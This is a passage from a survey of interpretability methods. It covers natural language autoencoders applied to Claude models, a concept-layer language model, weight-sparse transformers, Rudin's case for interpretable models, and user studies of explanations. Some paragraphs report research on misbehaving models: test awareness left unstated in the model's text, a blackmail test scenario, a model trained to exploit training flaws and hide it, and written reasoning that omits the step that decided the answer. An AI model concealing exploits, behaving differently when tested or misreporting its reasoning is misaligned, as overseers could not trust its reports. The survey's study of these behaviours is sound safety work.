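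Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) later questioned two main ingredients of this method, the gradient estimate and the preference for fluent text. In *ADAPT*, they tested both on sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For a sample of 50 features, the swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the gradient's shortlist, although the largest gains came more often from near the top. Their method first builds several texts from tokens that are likely under the model. It then mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps that are likely under the model, and keeps groups of texts separate so that they don't all converge on one solution. It reached higher activations than the method of Thompson and colleagues for 78.6 percent of 486 features from six layers.

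Fluency mattered less than results from images would suggest. On a second sample of 50 mostly difficult features, stronger penalties on improbable text only lowered the activation. Three raters, one of them an author, also judged how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern, and a moderate penalty barely changed their ratings. This is probably because even a jumble of tokens contains readable words, while a person can recognise nothing in a jumble of pixels. But the raters had already seen a description of each feature and examples of real text that activates it, so they were checking whether a prompt matched a pattern they knew. That is much easier than finding the pattern, and easier than the predictions Borowski and colleagues asked their participants to make.

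Other researchers still want fluent text. *ContextBench* (2025) offers a standard test for methods that have to activate a chosen feature with natural language. One of its own methods, as Cardoso and colleagues describe it, freezes the tokens that activate the feature most and has a second language model rewrite the words around them. The rewritten words come from the second model, which acts as the prior, so a reader shouldn't take them as part of what the feature detects. To find such words, Thompson and colleagues swap each token of a finished prompt for 32 alternatives and record how far the activation falls. Swapping words that only make the text fluent has little or no effect.

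### Putting activations into words

Activation maximization shows what a unit responds to across all inputs. A newer method describes, in ordinary English, what a model's activations contain at one token of one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed it at Anthropic and applied it to the company's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

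The method needs two more networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the vector of activations $h$ in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimizes the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

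where AR is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this error with the error of always guessing the average vector. If guessing gives 0.5 and the trained pair gives 0.15, the descriptions explain 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance. Their actual figures were between 0.6 and 0.8. Since the choice of a word has no gradient, the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes descriptions, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more probable.

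This objective does not require a description to be readable or true. Readability comes mainly from an earlier stage, in which both networks learn from summaries of text passages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after being told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where the passage ends. In early trials without this stage, some runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstruction kept improving. The summaries thus serve the same purpose as the prior in activation maximization. They make the result readable but add assumptions that do not come from the vector, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that they did not study these biases carefully.

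The researchers used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka and long before the model wrote its first Russian word. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. These findings led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples. As with the arm in the dumbbell images, nobody had to think of the answer beforehand. The method also did not require building a different model, which is the practical advantage of post-hoc methods.

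Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, stresses that people can read the output directly, whereas trained researchers have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders. A description can be readable and plausible without being faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested faithfulness in several other ways, most directly through interventions. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of this line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line ended with that word. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activations with the vector rebuilt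 from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may just have made that word more likely. In a further experiment that avoids this problem, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Odd answers were more common after changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description than after adding a random vector, although the edit did not name a particular number to favour. The behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and seems not to occur in the publicly available version of the model.

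Descriptions also make claims that can be checked against the text the model was reading. A substantial share of these claims are false, and that share did not fall during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions for neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the effect of deleting a single claim is a poor guide to whether it is true. The two networks showed little sign of using a hidden code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction.

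The claims that matter most for safety, such as the claim that a model represents its situation as a test, can't be checked against any text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined descriptions for 50 random tokens in each of many conversations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of the conversations had at least one description that identified a test, and in seven of those 10 evaluations the model never wrote that it suspected one. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions had such a description, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they added a vector representing being tested to the activations.

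This is good evidence that the measure moves in the right direction, but not that its values are accurate. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own text did, and missed it even at tokens right next to the written statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that the verbalizer might infer things that are not in the vector, which complicates another of their results. They gave automated investigators a model that had been trained on documents about a fictitious study of flaws in AI training, and taught to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Investigators with access to the descriptions could find the cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so it had learned from the same documents and could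 have supplied some of the answer itself.

### A language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs, puts named concepts between the last transformer layer and the output scores. During training, it learns to restore randomly masked tokens. It generates text one block at a time, filling in the masked tokens within each block in any order.

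To label the training text with named concepts, Madsen and colleagues had a language model attach about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages, then merged the tags into over 33,000 concepts, including topics, tones and purposes. A smaller network learned to assign these concepts and then labelled all the training text, about 11 billion passages.

For each token, the transformer produces a vector $h$, which the concept layer splits into three parts:

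$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j .$$

Each $k_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly a named concept is present, and $K_i$ is a learned vector for that concept. The second part works the same way for about 100,000 concepts that the model finds for itself and that have no names. The last part, $\varepsilon$, is a residual for everything else. Since the output scores are weighted sums of the entries of $\bar h$, the score of a token $y$ also splits exactly:

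$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y), \qquad \phi_c(y) = k_c\, K_c^\top W_y ,$$

where $W_y$ is the weight vector for token $y$ and $\rho(y)$ the contribution of the residual. The formula for $\phi_c$ is the same for unnamed concepts, with $u_j$ and $U_j$.

Suppose three concepts contribute 2.1, 0.9 and −0.4 to the score of "boat" and the residual contributes 0.6, for a total of 3.2. We can calculate that removing the first concept lowers the score to 1.1 without running the model again. The new score alone doesn't determine whether "boat" remains the most probable word, because the same concept may also have raised the scores of other words.

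The calculation assumes that the residual stays at 0.6. However, Madsen and colleagues define the residual as whatever the concepts leave over, $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$, so the three parts always add up to the vector that the transformer produced. If we removed the first concept and then recomputed the residual, the residual's contribution would rise to 2.7 and the score would still be 3.2. The sums would be just as exact if we attached thousands of random concepts to an ordinary language model. The concept layer is therefore informative only if training produces a model that can work largely without the residual and concepts that match their names.

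### What the training rewards

The objective has four terms,

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{concept}} L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{indep}} L_{\text{indep}} .$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the cross-entropy on the masked tokens, computed from $\bar h$. The residual is sometimes dropped during training so that the model relies on it less.

The concept loss compares the named concepts with their labels. These labels apply to whole passages and do not indicate which word expresses the concept, so the loss uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

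$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

If a concept has values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three masked tokens, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93. One high value at any token is enough to make the result high, so the model can match the label while placing the concept at the wrong word, and the loss would hardly change.

$L_{\text{rec}}$ trains the unnamed concepts to rebuild the part of $h$ that the correct named concepts do not cover, which makes the residual smaller. $L_{\text{indep}}$ penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts so that they don't encode the same information. Correlation only measures linear relations, so the two parts can still share information, as $a$ and $a^2$ did. To limit leakage, the program also replaces the model's named concept values with the correct labels, always at the start of training and less often later. This helps, but the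 model's own values can still carry information beyond their names whenever the output depends on them.

*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' post announcing the model, reports that over 84 percent of the contribution to predictions comes from the concept layer. This share is the total size of the contributions from named and unnamed concepts, ignoring sign, divided by the same total plus the size of the residual. In our example, if the contributions of 2.1 and 0.9 come from named concepts, the −0.4 comes from an unnamed one and the residual has size 0.6, the concept layer's share is (3.0 + 0.4) / (3.0 + 0.4 + 0.6), or 85 percent. The named concepts alone account for 75 percent. Because the published figure combines named and unnamed concepts, it does not show how much of a prediction a person could read. Guide Labs also removed the residual and found only a small effect on several benchmarks.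 This is better evidence that predictions don't bypass the concepts, though it doesn't show what the unnamed concepts mean.

### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues judge models by five conditions, including the two already mentioned, agreement and validity. The first three in the table concern causal faithfulness, and the last two concern semantic faithfulness.

| Condition | What it requires | In Steerling-8B |
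|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | Every score is a sum that includes the concepts |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance | Exact for changes in the concept layer if the residual stays fixed |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the intervention | The model has seen masked tokens throughout training |
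| Interpretation | The description of a variable matches what the variable encodes | People rated concept names, and a language model compares names with learned vectors |
| Coverage | The explained part makes up at least a set share of the prediction, and users can see the rest | Over 84 percent, including unnamed concepts |

The exact sum can't predict the result when Madsen and colleagues steer the model towards a topic. They add the concept's vector to the activations in several transformer layers before the concept layer, and the change passes through nonlinear steps on its way to the output. When they suppressed the concept of academic publishing by subtracting its vector, the scores of publishing words fell, but those of unrelated words such as "problem" rose because their weights pointed the opposite way. The researchers now apply the subtraction only to words that the concept would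 have made more likely.

The main reason for choosing a diffusion model is that masking a word becomes a valid test of its influence, since the model has often seen masks. Steerling's scores for input words come from a related method, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the mask's embedding to the word's embedding. Training uses only the two ends of this line, a mask or a word, and never a mixture, although Madsen and colleagues describe the line as a path of states on which the model was trained. Masking seems safer than integrated gradients for checking a single word.

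Interpretation is the hardest condition to verify. Human raters scored the concept names 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted a set of characteristic words, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. The names therefore make sense to people, but this study tests the library of concepts, which existed before the model did, and not the variables inside the model. To check the variables, a language model judges whether the words that a concept's vector favours match the concept's name. Even if they match, the variable could also carry other information, as in the example of "sports" and gender.

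The announcement also promises that the system can trace each output to training data that "drove" it. Madsen and colleagues state more carefully in their report that the system finds similar passages and does not establish that these influenced the output.

### The company's results and the objections

The performance figures come from Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer reduced performance only slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale, while all their measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The experiments with small models are better evidence of the concept layer's effect on performance, because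 the models compared with Steerling-8B also differ from it in training data and design.

One objection is that the concept layer comes last, so Steerling can show that the concept "sailing" added 2.1 to the score of "boat", but not how the transformer below produced "sailing". The encoder in the prototype network of Li and colleagues was also unexplained, but in Steerling the unexplained part is nearly the whole model, since the concept layer has only 4 percent of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues accept this limitation. They call inherent interpretability a guarantee for particular questions about an output and explicitly do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

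Training on concept labels may also produce only the appearance of interpretability, since a large transformer could match the labels in ways that have little to do with how a person understands the concept. What happened with leg colour in the bird models makes this suspicion reasonable, but it is not evidence that Steerling's concepts are wrong. One could test it by changing whether a passage expresses a concept while keeping its topic and vocabulary as similar as possible. Guide Labs reports that the model detects known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2 percent, but a detector that relies on accompanying words could also score well.

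Madsen and colleagues reasonably counter that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts find different features in the same model, so a post-hoc explanation depends partly on chance. In their own design, the list of named concepts stays the same however often one trains the model. This answers Li and colleagues' complaint about rival explanations, at least for the named concepts. It doesn't answer it for the 100,000 unnamed concepts, which another training run may well divide up differently.

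### Transformers with very few connections

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the inside of the transformer readable instead of adding a readable layer at the end. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train models in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. Each unit therefore connects to only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

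The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that can still perform the task when everything outside it is frozen at its average activation. They usually required the circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86 percent for the right answer. When sparse and ordinary models had the same loss on their training text, the circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections.

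The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it includes every step from the token to the answer. In an early layer, one unit activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first unit to locate the mark and the second to determine its type.

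Gao and colleagues also disabled the circuits and left the rest of the network intact, which severely damaged performance on the tasks. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary in this sense, though they were selected to be sufficient. Freezing most of a network at its average activations also puts it in a state it was not trained for, so these tests would not meet Madsen and colleagues' validity condition.

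A better test came from a circuit that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. If this is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, while one bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1, so the circuit should measure less nesting in the long nested list than in the short flat one. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting these unexpected errors was a much harder test of the explanation than fitting the examples used to find it.

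Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits this closely, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took about a day of work. Finding a circuit is still a procedure applied after training. In a few cases the researchers merged or rescaled parts by hand, which they warn can hide units with several meanings. Some units also respond to things outside the task. The researchers call these models extremely inefficient to train and use, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have not yet scaled the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

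They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two models to exchange activations at every layer through small networks that translate between them, so that either model could take over part of the other's computation. The results are preliminary. If the method works on larger models, a network built to be readable would become a post-hoc explanation of one that is not, and the explanation's faithfulness would again depend on how well the translation works.

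### Reasons in the model's own words

Most users will never see a circuit or a list of concepts, and will rely on the reasons a model writes next to its answer. The evidence from 2026 on these reasons is mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that they help to predict a model's behaviour, and in the blackmail test the written text revealed a suspicion that the natural language autoencoder missed. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe cases in which Opus 4.6 worked out the correct answer to a problem, 24, several times in writing and then kept giving 48. In another case, a tool they had rigged returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had computed the answer before calling the tool, and a second post-hoc method supported this account. Written reasons can thus omit the step that decided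 the answer, or lead to a different answer from the one the model gives. A reader who has only the text can detect the second problem but not the first.

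## Accuracy, cost and use by people

A court that wants help predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend can buy a model that no one outside the company selling it can inspect and ask for an explanation with each prediction, or it can insist on a model simple enough for a judge to follow. Rudin (2018), who also helped to develop ProtoPNet, argues for the simpler model in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or kept secret by its owner.

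### Rudin's argument

Her first premise is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. She treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so a useful explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If the two agree in 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 percent, and users who cannot tell which cases these are have little reason to trust it in any given case.

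A second model built to explain the first can match its predictions and still be wrong about how it makes them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions by using race. A defendant might then read that the first model predicted an arrest because of his race, although it never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use for bail and parole. An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. In one of her examples, the saliency maps of a dog photograph look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

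The second premise is that interpretable models need not be less accurate. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules, produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The algorithm minimizes

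$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, a list of three rules that misclassifies 34 percent of cases has a total of 0.37. A list of five rules that misclassifies 33 percent has a total of 0.38, so the shorter list scores better.

Rudin adds that interpretability can improve accuracy over the course of a project. When she and her colleagues predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

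Interpretable models take more computing time and expert work to build, but Rudin considers this a small burden compared with the harm of a flawed decision about someone's freedom or health. Complicated systems also leave more room for human error. If clerks have an independent 1 percent chance of mistyping each entry, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. Judges may also have to weigh facts that the model ignores. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge could see this omission at once if the model were public.

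Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models. She suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise holds for explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but a statement can be true without being complete. In the earlier example of the hull and the water, the statement that removing the water leaves the boat score at 9 is exactly true, but nobody could rebuild the classifier from it alone. Similarly, a synthetic image made by activation maximization is one input with a known score, not an imitation of the model. The risk is that people will draw wrong conclusions from it.

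Partial explanations can also reveal faults. Rudin describes a network for X-ray images that had learned to rely on the word "portable" in some images, which indicated the type of equipment. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of an accurate model can suggest a hypothesis about the world, if researchers test it against independent evidence. A partial explanation may therefore justify examining a model more closely, even though it is a poor basis for sending someone to prison.

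The evidence for the second premise is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities such as age and number of offences. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, also write that the expected loss of accuracy seldom appears in practice. Accuracy is harder to preserve with images. In *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) ran the published code of four prototype networks on ImageNet, using a standard encoder that reaches 75.1 percent accuracy on its own. ProtoPNet reached 65.5 percent and a successor with movable prototypes reached 63.4 percent. The other two needed more than the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory.

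Tan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. B-cos networks lost less than two percentage points on the same collection, so the loss depends on the design. For language, the best available figure is for Steerling-8B, which came within about 10 percent of models of its size.

"Interpretable" also means different things in these comparisons. A judge can follow the three arrest rules from the first fact to the prediction. In a prototype network, a user can follow only the steps after the encoder, and in Steerling-8B only those after the transformer. Even if such a model matched the accuracy of a black box, a user could not follow its whole computation, as they can with Rudin's rule list. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy, and the B-cos results largely support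 this.

Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Her example is therefore a good argument against secrecy, but it is weaker evidence about deep networks, which are hard to understand even when every weight is public.

The argument also addresses people who can choose the model. A researcher who reaches a language model only through a web service cannot replace it with a rule list, and neither can an auditor examining the system a bank already uses. Rudin's proposed rules could change what organisations buy, but many would still need ways to examine the models they have. Companies may also resist because, as she points out, it is hard to charge per prediction for a model that fits on an index card.

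### Judging predictions with heatmaps and prototypes

Few studies have used the same task to test whether post-hoc and built-in explanations help people. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) did so with 950 participants recruited online, 50 for each of 19 small studies. It compared four methods on photographs of birds. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method that colours the regions important for a class. The other three, ProtoPNet, BagNet and ProtoTree, are networks built to be interpretable. BagNet adds up separate scores for small regions, and can show these scores as a heatmap. ProtoTree arranges matches with prototypes in a decision tree.

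In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds.

| Method | Correct predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) | Right species chosen when the model was correct (%) | Right species chosen when the model was wrong (%) |
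|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | not tested |

Neither approach was clearly better. Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They accepted the smallest share with ProtoPNet, so its explanations may have made people slightly more critical. Grad-CAM did best in the second task when the model was correct, but its success rate fell to chance when the model was wrong.

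The results for BagNet show that an exact explanation can still be hard for people to use. BagNet chooses the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so anyone who could compare the maps accurately would know its answer. When Kim and colleagues asked participants which species the model had predicted, they were right 50.4 percent of the time if the prediction was correct and 30.0 percent if it was wrong. With Grad-CAM, whose maps do not add up in this way, the figures were 69.2 and 53.6 percent. BagNet's maps for the most likely species probably looked too similar for participants to tell which had the highest total.

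The prototype networks' similarity scores differed from people's judgments of which pictures are similar. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the model's scores and participants' ratings was only 0.06. Participants could generally follow decision trees themselves, since they answered 86.5 percent of the questions about a simple one correctly.

Participants still valued having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percent more accurate in a low-risk setting and 10.9 percent in a high-risk one. The other results give little reason to think that this preference would lead to better decisions. However, the participants were not bird experts, and experts might have noticed details they missed.

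*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE did not show prototype networks as they work. HIVE grouped the prototypes by class, hid their similarity values and asked people for finely graded ratings, which are unreliable for vague concepts. The criticism is fair because participants could not see how much each match counted. But Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations after the full ProtoTree, with 511 decision nodes, overwhelmed people in pilot studies. A complete explanation would have represented the networks better, but it might have helped the participants even less.

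Kim and colleagues did not test activation maximization. They left out post-hoc methods that explain a whole class or network because their tasks were about individual decisions. In the earlier studies of synthetic images, people had to predict a unit's activation or find a planted trigger, so the percentages from those studies do not show how much activation maximization would help people with Kim and colleagues' tasks.

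### Removing parts from synthetic birds

People cannot see whether an explanation matches a network's computation, so Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) tested this without human judges. For *FunnyBirds*, they generated 50,500 pictures of birds in 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A program can remove a bird's beak and redraw the scene exactly as it would look without one.

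The training pictures included birds with missing parts, labelled with every species consistent with the remaining parts, so removing a wing from a test picture does not produce an input entirely new to the network. This meets the condition that Madsen and colleagues call validity.

To measure faithfulness, Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time and record how far the class score falls. They then compare the order of these changes with the order of importance given by the explanation:

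$$\mathrm{SD} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar\rho,$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation over the test pictures. Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, eyes and feet lowers the score by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. An explanation that swaps the wings and the tail but is otherwise right has a correlation of 0.9 and a score of 0.95. An explanation unrelated to the truth would score about 0.5.

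Other tests check whether the prediction stays the same when only the supposedly important parts remain, whether it changes when those parts are removed, and whether explanations for two species point to the parts that belong to each. Hesse and colleagues applied the tests to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

BagNet had the best overall score, and B-cos did better than competing methods on the same type of network. But a post-hoc method designed for vision transformers came second, and ProtoPNet, which is interpretable by design, did poorly on importance and on distinguishing between species. All the methods were weak at ranking the importance of parts. The post-hoc methods that work with any network scored better on VGG-16, an older network, than on ResNet-50, so a result for one network may not hold for another.

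An examination of 1,000 of ProtoPNet's matches helps to explain its scores. Only 510 paired patches that contained the same part of the bird. Of the patches in the test pictures, 26.3 percent touched none of the five parts, and 18.5 percent contained four or five of them. A user learns little from seeing that the network matched a tail with a foot.

BagNet scored highest in FunnyBirds, but in HIVE, when the model was correct, people chose the right bird more often with Grad-CAM than with BagNet. The two studies used different images and trained the networks separately, so their results are only loosely comparable. Still, they fit the view that describing a computation accurately is different from helping a person choose.

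The tests in FunnyBirds rely on some simplifications. To compare heatmaps with prototypes, Hesse and colleagues had to convert both into one importance value per part, and they warn that this is not entirely fair to every method. Removing parts one at a time can also miss effects that depend on two parts together. The tests again left out activation maximization, because they score explanations of single pictures. Researchers could still use the dataset to check whether the synthetic image that activation maximization produces for a species shows the parts the network needs.

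### When people can see how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing the inside of a simple model helps people notice its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features of an apartment or all eight. Half of the participants who had a model could see its coefficients, and the others saw only its predictions. These participants all saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation could cause differences between the groups.

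Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what the model would predict. Those who could see the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed most accurately, as the researchers had expected. They did not follow the model more closely than the other groups did, although following it would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. Participants who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct these errors. The same happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average. A likely reason is that the coefficients took up attention that people needed to notice the odd layout. When a fourth experiment added a note that these apartments were unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In the third experiment,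 participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those with the transparent model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

This result is awkward for Rudin's conclusion, because she recommends models like these linear ones with two or eight inputs. It shows that seeing a model's reasoning is not enough if people overlook the fact that makes the reasoning go wrong. It does not show that black boxes are better, since participants could have made the same correction with either presentation. Asking people for their own judgement first, or marking unusual cases, may help more than displaying another set of numbers. The experiments did not include post-hoc explanations or image networks, so they are not evidence about whether a heatmap or a synthetic image would have distracted people in the same way.

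Rossberg and colleagues tried to make explanations easier to read by choosing features before training. People rated how understandable each feature in two datasets was, and a program then selected five that were understandable and useful for prediction. A post-hoc method computed how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and a simple procedure turned the results into sentences. When participants rated explanations separately, those using the selected features scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. When participants compared two explanations directly, they preferred the ones using the selected features more often than chance would predict. Accuracy fell only slightly. The study measured what people find clear but did not establish whether clearer explanations help them catch errors.

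### Adding prototypes to a finished network

Tan and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the trained network unchanged. They split each class's weight vector $v$, by which the network multiplies the encoder's average vector, into a few part prototypes,

$$v = \tilde p_1 + \dots + \tilde p_k, \qquad \tilde p_i = \alpha_i p_i + r_i .$$

The vectors $p_i$ come from a procedure that breaks the encoded training images of a class into recurring components, such as a bird's head, wing and belly. The program scales them by $\alpha_i$ so that their sum is as close to $v$ as possible, then divides the remainder among them as $r_i$. The resulting pieces add up to $v$, so the class scores are exactly the same as before. Each piece has its own heatmap, and the averages of these maps add up to the class score.

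The contributions add up exactly to the score, but the credit can again be divided in more than one way. Suppose $v$ is (3, 2, 1) and the procedure finds a "head" vector (1, 0, 0) and a "wing" vector (0, 1, 0). Scaled by 3 and 2, they add up to (3, 2, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 1). An image with an average vector of (1, 1, 2) has a score of 7. The head contributes 5 and the wing 2 if the remainder goes to the head, or 3 and 4 if it goes to the wing. Tan and colleagues divide the remainder so that the heatmap of each share is similar to that of the part it joins, and the part still looks the same to a user.

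With three parts per class and no remainder, a ResNet-34 classified only 16.4 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Adding the remainder restored the original 75.1 percent, so most of the information that separates the classes must have been in the remainder, whose meaning is unclear, rather than in the parts the procedure found first. For a vision transformer, adding the remainder raised accuracy by less, from 50.8 to 76.3 percent.

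The prototypes added after training were nevertheless more consistent than those of networks designed to have them. On bird photographs with a ResNet-34 encoder, 62.3 percent of them responded to the same body part across pictures, compared with 15.1 percent for ProtoPNet. They also moved less under added noise with four of the five encoders, but not with VGG-19. Adding prototypes after training can thus make them more recognisable, but it still doesn't explain the encoder, and it can only find parts that the network already distinguishes.

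### Exact answers about edited inputs

A post-hoc method can also avoid approximation by asking the model itself. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. They call a tool inherently faithful if running the model decides whether its central claim is true. For a model $\pi$ and an edited input $s'$, the claim "the model would choose action $a$" is true exactly when

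$$\pi(s') = a .$$

A program can establish how an edit to the input affects a model's output by making the edit and running the model. The test does not use a second model to imitate the first, so Rudin's objection to imperfect imitations does not apply. The test is post-hoc, since it comes after training and works on any model that accepts edited inputs, but its result for the edited input is exact.

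The FAX system tests explanations that a language model writes for another model's decisions. The language model first drafts an explanation with the help of ordinary post-hoc methods. It then splits the draft into claims and tests each doubtful one up to three times. Suppose the draft claims that a game-playing model made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the model again. If the model still makes the pickaxe, FAX rejects the claim and either rewrites it or leaves it out of the final explanation.

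The researchers tested FAX on three models trained to play an open-world game with different goals. For each explanation, a language model derived five predictions of what the player would do in altered scenes, and a program ran the player to check them. With FAX, 46 percent of the predictions were correct, compared with 20 percent for the best alternative. FAX without its tests reached 17 percent, although its explanations were just as fluent. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running tests gave 18 percent, so the improvement did not come from rewriting.

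More than half of the predictions were still wrong, and no people took part. The evaluation may also favour FAX, because its questions are about edited scenes, which are what FAX has tested, and an explanation with simple claims may lead to easier predictions. FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the version without the tests.

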